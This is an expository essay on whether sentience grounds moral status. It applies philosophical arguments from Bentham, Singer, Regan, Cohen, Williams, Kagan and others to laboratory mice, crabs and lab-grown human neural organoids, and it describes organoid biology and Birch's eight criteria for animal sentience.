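# Moral status of animals and lab-grown neural tissue: applying sentience criteria across species and substrates

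## Moral status, sentience and lab-grown neural tissue

A being has moral status if its interests count for its own sake, not only because they matter to others. Many ethicists hold that a being has this status because it can feel, whatever its species. Philosophers developed this view with animals in mind, but since the early 2010s biologists have been growing small balls of human nervous tissue from stem cells. Anyone who accepts the view for animals has to work out what it implies for this tissue.

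A careless technician could damage a laboratory mouse, a crab or a neural organoid, which is a three-dimensional piece of tissue, about the size of a pea, that researchers grow in a dish to model part of the nervous system. Few people doubt that the technician could also wrong the mouse. The crab is a harder case. In *The Edge of Sentience*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch (2024) points out that its lineage parted from ours at least 560 million years ago and that its brain is organised very differently. Even so, the UK's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 covers crabs, on the advice of a team that Birch led. Unlike the mouse and the crab, the organoid is made of human cells, but it has no eyes, skin or limbs, and it can do none of the things that lead us to think a mouse is in pain.

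### Interests, consciousness and feeling

Scratching a parked car wrongs its owner but not the car, because nothing goes well or badly for a car. An interest is something that makes a being's life go better or worse for that being, and according to the book chapter *Moral Status*, only beings with interests can have moral status. Two further conditions apply: moral agents must have obligations about how to treat the being, and those obligations must rest on the being's own interests. Immanuel Kant thought that people should avoid cruelty to animals because it might lead them to mistreat other people. Someone who spares a mouse only for that reason has not granted it any moral status, because the obligation rests on other people's interests rather than the mouse's.

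Ethicists disagree about what moral status amounts to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, utilitarians judge an act by the total welfare it produces, and they count a mouse's pleasure and pain in that total. Others hold that we owe it to the mouse not to hurt it without justification, and that this reason can still apply even when hurting it would produce the best overall result. This second group naturally speaks of "wronging" a mouse, which utilitarians can also do, though their theory does not require it.

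Consciousness means having any subjective experience at all. Philosophers usually explain it with Thomas Nagel's phrase that there is "something it's like" to be a conscious creature. Birch admits that this is hardly a definition, but any richer one would build in assumptions that half the field rejects. In Birch's example, a child chasing a ball feels the effort and the air, but the ball feels nothing.

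Sentience is narrower than consciousness. It is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pain, distress or pleasure, so a creature could in principle be conscious without being sentient. The good or bad quality of an experience is called its valence. Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka have speculated that the first animals with nerve nets had a contentless sort of experience, something like static on a television screen. If that experience felt neither good nor bad, those animals were conscious but not sentient. Kataoka, Lee and Sawai (2024), in *Human Brain Organoid Research and Applications*, expect that if organoids ever have experiences, the first will be neutral in this way, and they call the legal consequences unclear. If welfare consists only of good and bad experiences, such an organoid has no welfare to protect, though some ethicists think neutral experience matters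 anyway.

The nature of valence is an open question. Birch sets out three accounts, using the pleasure of eating as an example. On one, the pleasure is simply a raw quality of the experience. On another, which Peter Carruthers defends, the experience represents the food as good for the eater. On the third, the experience contains something like a command to have more. All three treat valence as real, which is enough for the definition to work. Painkillers illustrate why valence is given so much weight. Nobody would want one that removed the sense of where an injury is but left the unpleasantness just as strong, whereas one that let the patient still locate the injury without minding it might be very useful.

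In 2022 a team that had trained cultured neurons to play the video game Pong called the cultures sentient, meaning only that they responded adaptively to stimulation. Birch objects that nearly all living cells would meet this definition, including those of a brain-dead patient.

Pain is also different from nociception, the nervous system's detection of damaging stimuli. When someone touches a hot plate, nociceptors in the skin respond to the heat and trigger a reflex that pulls the hand away. The person feels pain only after the hand has begun to move, so the pain cannot have started the movement. A crab that jerks back from a hot surface is therefore detecting heat, but this reaction alone doesn't show that it feels pain.

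The US National Academies, in *The Emerging Field of Human Neural Organoids, Transplants, and Chimeras* (2021), concluded that nociceptors are neither necessary nor sufficient for pain. Amputees report pain in limbs they no longer have. Painkillers that act on the brain and spinal cord can abolish pain while nociceptors keep firing, and direct stimulation of certain brain areas can produce pain without any injury. An organoid's lack of nociceptors therefore does not by itself prove that it cannot suffer. However, the National Academies judged the circuits behind pain to be vastly more sophisticated than anything in the organoids of 2021. They also conceded that neuroscientists would not recognise the circuits that give tissue the potential for pain if they saw them.

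### Some moral status, or as much as a person

Some philosophers think that moral status comes in degrees, so a mouse can have it but have less than a person. They call the highest degree full moral status. Its core, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes it, is a very strong presumption against killing a being, experimenting on it or making it suffer. On this account, nobody may kill one person to save several others, and the killer's enjoyment does not count in favour of the act at all. Some philosophers add strong reasons to help such beings and to treat them fairly. On a view that allows degrees, a rabbit has some status but not full status, so the reason not to kill it in a medical experiment is much weaker than the reason not to kill a human subject. Kant and Tom Regan recognised only one moral status, which a being either has or lacks.

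It is easy to read differences in status into cases that do not show any. Most people would save a drowning woman before a drowning rabbit. Peter Singer and Jeff McMahan both hold, on quite different grounds, that death is very bad for an ordinary adult human and not very bad for most animals. If they are right, the woman simply has more to lose, and the reason to save her would be stronger even if she and the rabbit had exactly the same status. (McMahan thinks they do not, but for other reasons.)

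*Organoid Ethical Typology* (Gaillard, Pence and Botbol‐Baum, 2025) argues that if a future organoid turned out to be sentient, researchers should treat it on a par with the sentient animals in the laboratory. If feeling is what grounds moral status, human cells alone do not make the tissue a patient. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* raises a problem for theories of this kind. Sentience may come in degrees, so theories that base moral status on it also need to specify how much is enough. That could become a practical question for tissue that matures over many months.

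### How researchers grow a neural organoid

Lab-grown neural tissue usually starts as ordinary cells from a donor's skin or blood. According to *Optimization of cerebral organoids*, Takahashi and colleagues showed in 2007 that mature human cells turn back into stem cells if researchers make them produce four proteins that control other genes (Oct3/4, Sox2, Klf4 and c-Myc). The resulting cells are pluripotent, meaning they can develop into many cell types. Some laboratories start instead with stem cells from donated embryos.

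Next the researchers let the stem cells clump together, steer them into becoming the embryonic tissue that gives rise to the nervous system, and embed the clump in a supporting gel. They can add growth factors to guide the tissue towards a single region, such as the cortex, the brain's outer layer. If they mostly leave it alone, it develops features of several regions. These unguided organoids let researchers study how regions interact, but they vary a good deal from one to the next.

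After that, the cells develop largely on their own. They divide, migrate and sort themselves into zones of dividing precursor cells and layers of maturing neurons, roughly as they would in an embryo. Biologists call this self-organisation, and it distinguishes an organoid from a flat sheet of neurons on glass.

Japanese researchers had grown clumps with some features of the forebrain by 2008. *Cerebral organoids model human brain development and microcephaly* (Lancaster et al., 2013) introduced the method that established the field. The team grew unguided organoids from reprogrammed cells and used them to study microcephaly, a disorder in which the brain stays abnormally small and which is hard to reproduce in mice. Organoids from a patient's cells grew less than normal ones. Their precursor cells turned into neurons too early, which would leave too few precursors to keep dividing. Juergen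 Knoblich, who led the study, told The Scientist, in *Lab Grown Model Brains*, that the organoids were not "brains-in-a-jar" and matched brain development only through about the first nine weeks of pregnancy.

Later organoids have developed further. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, in *Neural organoids in research* (2024), compares their cells and molecules with those of a fetal brain up to about six months after conception. But organoids do not have a fetal brain's anatomy, and no one has grown a whole brain, even a simple one. By 2021, according to the National Academies, laboratories had kept organoids in culture for more than nine months.

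### Size and missing parts

An organoid in a dish stops growing at about four millimetres across. It has no blood vessels, so oxygen and nutrients have to seep in from the surrounding liquid. In a larger organoid they do not reach the middle, and the core often dies.

That limits the number of cells. The bioethicist Hank Greely told The Scientist, in *Human Neural Organoid Research Needs Better Regulation*, that the largest organoids have one or two million neurons. A mouse brain has about 68 million, including about 14 million in the cortex. The organoid researcher Sergiu Pașca put the human figure at close to 86 billion in an interview with Carroll (2026), *Sergiu Pasca on What We Can Learn from Artificial Brain Organoids*. So a mouse has at least thirty times as many neurons as the largest organoid, and a person has over 40,000 times as many. The National Academies reached about the same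 human ratio by counting all cells, not just neurons, but they put the human total at 100 billion, whereas Pașca's numbers imply closer to 170 billion.

The organoid's small size alone is a poor reason to dismiss the possibility that it is sentient. A bee has only about a million neurons, and Birch takes the possibility of sentience in bees seriously. He puts more weight on an organoid being a piece of tissue, not an animal. Neuroscientists have experimented on small samples of cortex for many years, and no one has suggested that the samples felt anything.

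A typical brain organoid receives no signals from sense organs and has no muscles to move. Most consist of cortical tissue with no brainstem, which regulates sleep and waking. Pașca counts close to 2,000 cell types in the human brain, and organoids contain only some of them. In 2021 the National Academies found that organoid neurons did not mature beyond the stage typical of a newborn.

Researchers have begun to overcome some of these limits. They can join organoids of different types into an assembloid, whose parts form connected circuits. In one assembloid of cortex, spinal cord and muscle, stimulating the cortical part made the muscle twitch. Researchers also graft organoids into the brains of living animals, where the host's blood vessels grow into the graft and the graft's neurons can connect with the host's. The most extensive example is the xenocortical mouse, which has human organoids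 in place of most of its own cortex.

### The order of the task

Judging the mouse, the crab and the organoid by one standard requires first deciding what gives a being moral status, because that determines what to look for in each. Jeremy Bentham and Peter Singer argued that it is the capacity to feel. Another view is that a being's species matters in itself, a position that Singer and other critics call speciesism.

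If moral status depends on the capacity to feel, the next step is to gather evidence of that capacity. Researchers look for markers, observable features of anatomy or behaviour that they treat as signs of sentience. Researchers devised these markers for animals, and it takes some work to establish whether they also indicate sentience in a different substrate, meaning a different material or organisation that might support a mind.

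The evidence will not establish with certainty whether crabs can feel, let alone organoids, so we have to decide how much protection the mere possibility of feeling warrants. Protecting one being can also harm another. If an organoid could replace a mouse in an experiment, banning the use of the organoid might lead to the mouse's death, so someone has to weigh the two against each other. These judgments also have to be consistent. A person who agonises over a dish of neurons but drops a live crab into boiling water should be able to justify treating them differently.

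## Why sentience rather than species, and the objections

The best-known argument for basing moral status on sentience comes from Jeremy Bentham's note to a chapter on criminal law, *Of the Limits of the Penal Branch of Jurisprudence* (1789). Bentham complained that ancient jurists had neglected the interests of animals and classed them as things. He wrote that the French had already discovered that black skin is no reason to abandon a person to a tormentor, and he hoped people would one day recognise that the number of a creature's legs, the hair on its skin or its tail is no better a reason.

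He then considered reason and speech. A grown horse or dog is more rational than a month-old baby and easier to communicate with, so neither ability separates all humans from all animals. Even if babies were cleverer than horses, he thought, it would not matter, because the question is "Can they suffer?" This argument is more important than the comparison with babies because it explains why reason is the wrong criterion. A whipping is bad for a horse because of how it feels, and it would hurt just as much if the horse were less intelligent.

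In the rest of the note, which people who quote the line often leave out, Bentham saw nothing wrong with eating animals. He argued that they do not dread death long in advance as we do, that we can kill them faster and less painfully than nature would, and that they are none the worse for being dead. He objected to tormenting them, but according to *Bentham on the Moral and Legal Status of Animals*, a dissertation on his writings, he also defended making animals work and even hunting them. So one can hold that an animal's suffering counts without holding that killing it is as bad as killing a person.

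### Equal consideration of interests

In *All Animals Are Equal* (1986, first published in 1974), Peter Singer built a general principle on Bentham's remark, starting with equality among humans. People differ in intelligence, in moral capacity and even in how much pleasure and pain they can feel, so "all humans are equal" would be false as a statement of fact. Singer took it instead as a rule about how to treat people, that each person's interests should get the same weight as the similar interests of anyone else. But if the rule ignores how intelligent someone is, there is no obvious reason to apply it only to humans. If greater intelligence doesn't entitle one human to use another, it's hard to see how it entitles humans to use mice.

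The rule of equal consideration applies to all beings with interests, and only to them. Singer holds that sentience, the capacity to suffer or enjoy, is both necessary and sufficient for having interests. A mouse has an interest in not being kicked because it will suffer, whereas a stone has no interests.

Equal consideration is not equal treatment. A pig cannot vote, so a right to vote would be meaningless for it, just as a right to an abortion is meaningless for a man. Nor does the principle make a human and a mouse equally badly off after the same injury. Suppose a hot plate burns a technician and a mouse, and both feel pain of the same intensity for the same time. The two pains count equally. If the technician then lies awake for a week worrying about the scar, that is further suffering, and it counts as well. (How anyone could compare pain across such different creatures is a separate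 problem.)

The principle does not make all killing equally wrong either. In a footnote, Singer allows that killing a human may be wrong partly because most humans are aware of themselves as existing over time and have plans for the future. A being without such plans would lose less by dying. He notes that this position, which he takes from the philosopher Michael Tooley, implies that killing a newborn baby would be less serious than killing some of the higher mammals. Singer therefore used suffering, rather than killing, as his main evidence of speciesism, a word he borrowed from Richard Ryder.

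### The argument from species overlap

Bentham's remark about the horse and the baby has grown into what philosophers usually call the argument from marginal cases. Its central claim is that no capacity separates all humans from all other animals.

1. If one being has a higher moral status than another, some morally relevant difference between them must explain why.
2. The only relevant differences are differences in what the two individuals are themselves capable of.
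3. Some animals have relevant capacities at least as great as those of some humans.
4. So those humans do not have a higher moral status than those animals.
5. Those humans have a moral status that forbids harmful experiments on them for other people's benefit.
6. So those animals have it too.

Premise 1 is hard to reject. Without it, a racist would not owe anyone an explanation.

Premise 3 is mostly a factual claim, and Singer defends it by asking experimenters whether they would do the same thing to an orphaned baby if many people would die otherwise. If not, he argues, their willingness to use adult apes, cats or mice is simple discrimination, because these animals are more aware of what is happening to them than an infant is and, so far as we can tell, at least as sensitive to pain. This is a bold claim about mice, but the argument only needs the comparison to hold for one kind of animal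 and one group of humans.

The natural reply is that the infant will grow up. Singer answers that a fetus has the same potential, and so do an egg and a sperm together, so anyone who relies on potential must oppose abortion and perhaps contraception too. The point about eggs and sperm is weak because an egg and a sperm that have not joined are not one individual with a future. His much better answer is that some humans have severe, irreversible brain damage, and we cannot distinguish them from animals by their potential.

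The philosopher R. G. Frey denied premise 5. He held that the value of a life depends on its quality and that some severely impaired humans have lives worth much less than a normal adult's. Someone who shares his view can accept steps 1 to 4 and conclude that these humans have less protection than we thought, without changing the status of animals. The overlap argument by itself therefore shows only that we must either raise the status of animals or lower that of some humans, and most people find the second option appalling.

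The overlap argument also doesn't single out sentience. Someone could accept every step and still think the relevant capacity is memory or the ability to form plans. The reason for choosing sentience is Bentham's point about the whipping, which the overlap argument supports only by ruling out reason and speech.

That leaves premise 2, which McMahan calls moral individualism. Most defenders of a special human status attack this premise, in very different ways.

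### Being the subject of a life

Tom Regan accepted that individual capacities matter, but his criterion included more than the capacity for pain. In *The Case for Animal Rights*, Regan (2004) wrote that animals such as rabbits and raccoons see and hear, believe and desire, remember and anticipate, and that what happens to them matters to them. He called such a being a "subject-of-a-life" and held that each one has inherent value as an individual, regardless of its quality of life or usefulness to others. This value has no degrees, so a rabbit that has it has as much as a human. This was his answer to Frey, who he thought had confused how well a life is going with the value of the individual living it.

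Regan's view differs greatly from Singer's in practice. If a painful experiment on ten rabbits would prevent much greater suffering, and nothing else would, a utilitarian has to approve of it. Regan has to reject it because, in his view, every subject-of-a-life has a right to respectful treatment, and benefits to others, however many, do not justify deliberately harming it. He concluded that people should stop using animals for research and food, and that larger cages would not be enough.

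Singer thought Regan's objection to animal experiments was inconsistent with his willingness to throw a dog off an overcrowded lifeboat to save a human. Regan replied that those in the lifeboat are not there because someone violated their rights, whereas laboratory animals are in cages because people treat them as resources. This difference explains why one can object to the experiments without objecting to the choice in the lifeboat.

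Regan's theory is less helpful in borderline cases. He drew his line at mentally normal mammals aged one year or more because he wanted to start with cases that few people would dispute. He later argued that birds are very probably subjects-of-a-life and that fish may be. He claimed that being a subject-of-a-life is sufficient for inherent value, but not that it is necessary. The theory therefore leaves open whether inherent value belongs to a crab that feels pain but anticipates nothing, or to a piece of tissue that has brief unpleasant sensations and no memory of them. It also leaves open the status of human newborns, who fall below the line. A criterion that can't settle the status of newborns is of little use for judging crabs and organoids, whereas sentience at least gives a reason to care about pain in all three.

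### Membership of a rational kind

Carl Cohen, in *The Case for the Use of Animals in Biomedical Research* (1986), gave the most direct defence of animal experiments and openly called himself a speciesist. He argued that a right is a claim one party can make against another, and that such claims make sense only in a community of beings who can grasp moral rules and sometimes put them above their own interests. He concluded that wolves and mice have no rights because they cannot do this.

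Cohen saw that many humans cannot make moral judgments either. He answered that humans are the kind of being that makes moral choices, and that a person who is senile or brain-damaged still belongs to that kind, so the capacity should not be tested person by person. This argument has some force, because we judge what counts as an injury or a disability partly by what is normal for the creature's kind. Something has gone wrong for a woman who loses the power of reason, but not for a dog that never reasons about ethics.

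But it does not follow that she keeps the *status* that goes with the lost capacity. Nobis (2004), in *Carl Cohen's 'Kind' Arguments For Animal Rights and Against Human Rights*, compares Cohen's principle to a rule that lets a student fail every test and still pass the class because the other students are passing. He also argues that the principle proves too much, since each of us belongs to many kinds. If sharing a kind with moral agents is enough for rights, a mouse has rights, because mice and moral agents are both mammals. Cohen could answer that species is the kind that matters, but that would assume what he set out to show. And Cohen's remark that disabled humans "retain" what animals never had is false of someone born with a brain that could never have supported moral judgment. McMahan (2005), in *Our Fellow Creatures*, likewise rejects the idea that higher capacities belong to the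 nature of all humans, including those who lack them.

Cohen and Singer both think animal suffering matters morally, but they disagree about how much. Cohen says that animals can certainly suffer and that we owe them decency and concern as sentient creatures. He says he has a duty to exercise his dog, though the dog has no right to it. On the definition of moral status used here, Cohen's dog seems to have some. But he denies that its pain counts as much as a person's. He argues that anyone who counts them equally must say either that rodents have every human right or that humans have none. This does not follow, because the pig in Singer's example has equal consideration but no right to vote.

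Cohen's utilitarian argument is better. Anyone who counts the suffering that experiments cause must also count the suffering that the resulting vaccines and treatments prevent. That is correct, and it may justify some experiments, but it would also justify them on orphaned infants unless something else rules that out.

### Loyalty to our own species

Critics of speciesism ask for a reason to favour humans. Bernard Williams, in *The Human Prejudice* (2008), thought that "it's a human being" was already a reason. When we hear that people are trapped in a burning building, we send help without asking whether they are rational or self-aware.

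Williams denied that this commits us to thinking humans are more important in the scheme of things. He argued that there is no such scheme, because the universe has no point of view. Humans are more important *to us*, which is unsurprising, since we are doing the valuing. He also thought the comparison with racism was misleading. When racists had to defend themselves, they seldom appealed to skin colour alone, but made up false claims about intelligence or character. People who put humans first usually offer no such further claims and feel no need of them.

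Williams then asked Singer, in turn, to justify why self-awareness or rationality should matter when being human does not. If they matter because we value them, we value humanity as well. If they matter because they are simply better, someone has to explain from whose point of view they are better. Utilitarians sometimes imagine an ideal observer who takes on everyone's suffering impartially. Williams replied that anyone who really took on all the world's suffering, even for a few seconds, would find it unbearable and want to destroy the planet to end it.

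The last argument is the weakest. An observer who took on all suffering would presumably take on all pleasure too, and both Singer and the Oxford philosopher Julian Savulescu complained that Williams had considered only a utilitarianism that ignores pleasure. Savulescu also objected that a racist could treat race as a basic reason, just as Williams treats humanity, without inventing claims about intelligence. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends Williams on this point, arguing that Williams was describing how these attitudes have actually worked and that a fact about us can be deep even if it could have been otherwise. That may be right, but a deep fact about us doesn't justify the attitude, and Williams himself conceded that the difference in structure does not prove the attitude isn't a prejudice.

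A better reply for the sentience view is that being burned is bad from the mouse's own point of view, so the argument doesn't need the universe to have one. Williams would answer that this gives us a reason to act only because humans already have sympathies that extend to animals, and he was in favour of extending them. That leaves the two sides fairly close. Williams has made a good case that loyalty to our own species can be a reason to help humans first, but he has not shown that it is a reason to ignore what we do to mice. Similarly, loyalty to my family lets me feed my own children before a stranger's, but it doesn't let me experiment on the stranger's children. Grau finds the arguments against factory farming "utterly convincing" and leaves open how much being human should count.

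### Fellowship and family

Cora Diamond, herself a vegetarian, criticized the arguments for vegetarianism in *Eating Meat and Eating People* (1978). She noted that we do not eat amputated limbs or our dead, even people killed in car accidents whose flesh might be perfectly good. No one's interests explain this. The dead do not suffer, and although the thought of eating them would distress the living, that distress comes from what they already think it is to eat a person. She also pointed out that, by Singer's reasoning, there is nothing odd about a vegetarian eating a cow killed by lightning.

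Diamond concluded that we form the idea of a "human being" by giving people names, holding funerals for them and sitting round a table at which, as she put it, "WE eat THEM", so the term is not a label for a set of capacities. Comparing what a two-day-old child and a puppy can do will not explain why we hold a funeral for the child and not for the puppy. In her view, trying to blur the line between humans and animals to make us care more about animals removes what makes us capable of caring. She preferred to appeal to our sense of an animal as a fellow creature. George Orwell, fighting in Spain, found that he could not shoot an enemy soldier who was running along a trench holding up his trousers, because he now saw the man as a creature like himself rather than a "Fascist". Diamond thought that we can see animals in a similar way, though less vividly.

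Eva Kittay made a more personal version of the objection in *At the Margins of Moral Personhood* (2005). Her daughter Sesha has very severe cognitive disabilities, and Kittay objected to philosophers who compare people like her with dogs and pigs. Kittay thought that people belong to the human community in the way children belong to a family, without having to pass a test of abilities. She also thought that a philosopher who lists what Sesha cannot do misses most of what matters about her, including her relationships.

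McMahan rejects the claim that sharing in a human form of life gives every human a higher status than any animal. One difficulty with the claim is that relationships give reasons mainly to the people in them. Kittay has duties to Sesha that a stranger lacks, but a stranger must not experiment on Sesha either, or on an orphan whom nobody loved. If the reply is that everyone is some mother's child, the relationship starts to look like biological descent again. Diamond herself raised another difficulty, which is that practices can be cruel. People in a slave society also learn who is a master and who is a slave by living with the distinction. She said she did not think it worked quite that way, but did not explain in any detail why not.

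Her point about corpses survives these objections, but it supports less than it first seems to. A corpse has no interests, so our respect for it is not a matter of moral status. Morality involves more than protecting interests. We might have good reasons to handle human tissue respectfully even if we were certain that it felt nothing, but those reasons would not make a living mouse's pain matter any less.

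### Those who could have been persons

Shelly Kagan accepts that species does not matter in itself. In *What's Wrong with Speciesism?* (2016), he suggested that most people who seem to be speciesists really favour persons, beings with a rich awareness of themselves and their future. They would not treat Superman as an animal merely because he comes from Krypton. To account for humans who are not persons, Kagan proposed the category of modal persons, beings that *could have been* persons. Someone whose brain was damaged at birth could have been a person if the birth had gone differently, but a mouse could not. Kagan thought that this might give such a human a higher status than a mouse, though perhaps not as high as a person's.

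This proposal explains a common conviction about disabled humans without appealing to species, but it is unclear why a lost possibility should affect how much someone's pain counts now. A man who could have been king isn't entitled to the crown for that reason, though we may pity him. The proposal is also harder to apply to genetic impairments. If avoiding the impairment would have required a different genome, the resulting embryo may have been a different individual, in which case the impaired human could never have been a person.

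In *How to Count Animals, more or less* (2019), Kagan went on to reject equal consideration. He argued that beings with more sophisticated minds have a higher status, so the same amount of pain counts for more in a person than in a mouse. This seems to imply that cleverer humans count for more than others. Kagan proposed to avoid this by using only a few broad levels of status in practice, with all ordinary persons on the same one. That is a sensible rule for lawmaking, but it leaves unclear why differences in mental sophistication should matter between species and not between ordinary persons.

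### A Kantian argument for animals

Kant held that only rational beings are ends in themselves, and Cohen draws on this tradition when he denies rights to animals. Christine Korsgaard, herself a Kantian, thinks Kant drew the wrong conclusion from his own argument. In *Fellow Creatures* (2018) she reconstructs it roughly as follows. When I eat because I am hungry, or have a tooth treated because it hurts, I treat my own good as worth pursuing, and I expect others to respect it. Food and relief from pain are good for me because I am an animal, a creature for whom things can go well or badly, and not because I am rational. So in acting this way I assume that the good of such a creature matters. Other animals are such creatures too, so I cannot consistently deny that their good matters.

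Cohen would object that animals cannot take part in making moral law. Korsgaard answers that only rational beings can bind themselves by moral rules, but they can make rules that also protect beings who cannot.

The argument depends on the third step. A more traditional Kantian will say I assume only that my good matters because a rational being has chosen to pursue it, which would exclude animals again. But Korsgaard describes toothache more naturally, since the pain seems to warrant relief before I have made any choice about it.

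Her argument reaches nearly the same conclusion as Bentham's by very different reasoning. She distrusts the utilitarian habit of adding up welfare across individuals, because what is good is always good *for* someone. But she too asks whether a creature has a point of view from which its life goes well or badly.

### Whether sentience is necessary

None of these writers thinks that an animal's suffering counts for nothing. They disagree about how much it counts and what else might count. So there is wide agreement that sentience is sufficient for *some* moral status, but much less agreement about whether it is necessary.

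In *Reality+* (2022), David Chalmers imagines conscious beings who perceive, think and may have serious intellectual and moral goals, but never feel pleasure, pain or any emotion. He calls them Vulcans, after the unemotional species in *Star Trek*. Singer's stone argument implies that Vulcans have no interests. Yet killing one for a minor convenience seems monstrous, and Chalmers concludes that consciousness is what matters, even if it feels neither good nor bad.

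Neural organoids could make consciousness without feeling more than a thought experiment. Natural selection has probably kept the two together in animals, but *Some Perspectives on Moral Status of Human Brain Organoids* (Yokoro, 2023) points out that researchers in a laboratory might grow only the brain regions that support a particular kind of experience. Yokoro imagines an organoid that sees the colour of a piece of chocolate and smells it, but feels no pleasure or displeasure. He is inclined to think that it could have moral status. He draws on the philosopher Uriah Kriegel, who holds that each conscious subject has a kind of authority over its own experience that no one else can correct, and that this gives it a dignity others should respect. But he also reports a thought experiment from Andrew Lee that counts against this view. It compares a world of organisms whose only experience is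 of brightness with a world of organisms that experience nothing, and it's not at all obvious that the first world is better.

Lee's case helps explain our reaction to Chalmers's. The Vulcans have projects, and killing a Vulcan ends them. If we remove the projects and leave only the experience of brightness, most of the horror goes too. So the Vulcans are better evidence that goals matter than that bare consciousness does.

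Some philosophers ground moral status in goals. On a common theory of welfare, a life goes well when the being's desires are satisfied, and a being could perhaps have desires without feelings. Kagan is sympathetic to the idea that agency can be enough. But it is hard to say what counts as a desire. A thermostat could be said to have the goal of keeping a room at twenty degrees, yet no one thinks we wrong it by opening a window. If we add that the goal must matter to the being from its own point of view, we are requiring consciousness, and we may be requiring feeling too, because it is hard to see how something could matter to a creature that is entirely indifferent to whether it happens. Chalmers would say that things can matter to the Vulcans, who are conscious but feel no pleasure or pain.

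The dispute is less pressing for crabs and organoids than for Vulcans. An organoid in a dish has no evident plans, so if it had conscious experience without valence, it would be much more like Lee's brightness organism than a Vulcan. The case for protecting it would be weak but not absurd. Sentience remains the best-supported ground for moral status in these cases, though a being with real goals and no feelings might also count.

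### An organoid and an embryo

A neural organoid and a human embryo show how much moral status depends on the criterion chosen. Both are alive and have a human genome, but only the embryo can develop into a baby. The organoid, however, may contain active neurons, which a two-week-old embryo lacks.

| Proposed ground of moral status | Early human embryo | Neural organoid |
|---|---|---|
| Having a human genome | Meets it | Meets it, but so does a blood sample |
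| Being an organism of the human species | Disputed | Fails it |
| Having the potential to become a person | Meets it | Fails it, or very nearly |
| Being able to feel now | Fails it | No good evidence so far, and harder to rule out as the tissue becomes more complex |

As the table shows, "human" cannot simply mean "made of human cells", because a surgeon who removes a tumour would then be destroying something with moral status. Defenders of the species view generally mean a whole human organism, which excludes organoids, however complex they become. The uncomfortable result is that if an organoid one day felt pain, someone who cared only about species membership would have no reason to mind, although every cell in it was human.

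Defenders of the species view disagree about whether a human embryo is a human being. Many opponents of abortion think it is one from conception. Williams thought being human mattered a great deal, but he held that a human embryo is not a human being, just as a cow embryo is not a cow. He recalled that Jonathan Glover had infuriated a "pro-life" campaigner by remarking that the man would complain if he ordered a chicken dinner and was served an omelette made of fertilised eggs.

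Yokoro compares neural organoids to patients in a persistent vegetative state. We treat such a patient as one of us, like a member of the family, even if the patient has no consciousness left, and Yokoro suggests that an organoid might belong to the same "we" because it comes from a human donor. The analogy is strained because the patient is a whole person with a past, and usually with relatives who remember it. A kidney organoid from the same donor would also seem to have just as good a claim to be family, yet nobody proposes to treat it that way.

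*When to create embryos or organoids for research* (Porsdam Mann, Savulescu and Earp, 2025) works out what these views imply for the laboratory. For anyone who relies on species membership or potential, organoids are less troubling than embryos, as people usually assume, provided researchers keep the organoids within careful limits. But someone who relies on present capacities may have reason to prefer embryos. Natural embryonic tissue has blood vessels and an orderly structure that organoids lack, and scientists know much more about when feeling could begin in it. Touch sensitivity starts at about eight weeks of gestation, and the pathways that carry pain signals reach the cortex at about 23 to 24 weeks. According to the paper, conscious pain is unlikely before 28 weeks. There is no such timetable for organoids. The paper also warns against overconfidence, since doctors once believed that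 newborn babies felt no pain.

They also argue that neither approach justifies the rule in many countries that researchers may not keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory beyond 14 days. The limit marks roughly the point after which an embryo can no longer split into twins. That is two weeks too late if moral status begins at conception, and months too early if it depends on feeling.

UK law has a similar gap. Jackson (2024), in *Future challenges for UK regulation of brain organoid research*, explains that it controls embryo research strictly, while its rules for other human tissue mainly protect the donor, who must give informed consent. An organoid with months of neural activity therefore has almost no legal protection of its own, even though an embryo with no nervous system is strongly protected. If such tissue ever became able to feel, Jackson writes, the law might for the first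 time have to consider the tissue's interests as well as the donor's.

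## How sentience is scored in animals

Nobody can observe a crab's pain directly. We can ask other people what they feel, and we can compare other mammals' brains with our own. All mammals have a neocortex, the layered outer tissue that scientists link most closely to experience in humans, and hardly any scientists now doubt that mammals feel. Birds lack the layers but have a structure with similar connections. Fish have nothing closely resembling a neocortex, and the brains of crabs and octopuses do not share the division into forebrain, midbrain and hindbrain. For these animals, researchers must rely much more on behaviour.

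The UK's environment department commissioned the London School of Economics to review whether animal welfare law should cover cephalopods (octopuses, squid, cuttlefish and nautiluses) and decapod crustaceans (crabs, lobsters, shrimps and their relatives). In *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans*, Birch, Burn and colleagues (2021) judged more than 300 studies against eight criteria. They recommended that the law cover both groups, and this advice led to the 2022 Act that protects crabs.

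### The eight criteria

Each criterion is a marker, and the first four concern the nervous system and its chemistry.

1. The animal has nociceptors.
2. It has brain regions that combine information from different senses.
3. Nerve pathways connect the nociceptors to those brain regions.
4. Painkillers, anaesthetics, anti-anxiety drugs or the animal's own neurotransmitters alter its response to harmful stimuli, in the way we would expect if they were altering pain or distress.
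5. It trades off avoiding harm against gaining a reward, flexibly enough to suggest that its brain weighs the two on a common scale.
6. It guards, rubs or tends an injury in a way that suggests it registers where on its body the injury is.
7. It learns to associate harmful stimuli with neutral ones, or learns new ways of avoiding harm.
8. When injured, it shows that it values a painkiller or anaesthetic, for example by learning to go where it can get one.

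The list revises one that a working party of the Institute of Medical Ethics drew up in 1991 with vertebrates in mind. Under the older list, any response to harm that resembled ours counted, including reflexes. Sensitisation, in which an animal becomes more responsive after a harmful stimulus, could also count. Birch and colleagues excluded it because jellyfish and sea anemones show it without a central nervous system. They also no longer required opioids, since other animals may regulate pain with different chemicals.

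Some of these criteria are much better evidence than others. Nociceptors alone show very little. Learning is harder to assess because humans can form simple associations without being aware of it. Learning to connect two stimuli separated by a gap in time seems more closely linked to consciousness, and fruit flies can do this too, according to *Behavioural Indicators of Pain and Suffering in Arthropods*. The last criterion is the most persuasive because it bears on valence. An animal that seeks out an anaesthetic only when injured is behaving as if the injury feels bad.

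### Turning the criteria into a verdict

Birch and colleagues rated their confidence that each group of animals met each criterion. "Very high" confidence means that the evidence leaves no room for reasonable doubt, and "high" means that they were convinced but some doubt remains. "Medium" means that they had concerns about the reliability of the evidence. "Low", "very low" and "no" confidence mean that there is little or no good evidence either way, so a low rating does not mean that the animals probably fail the criterion.

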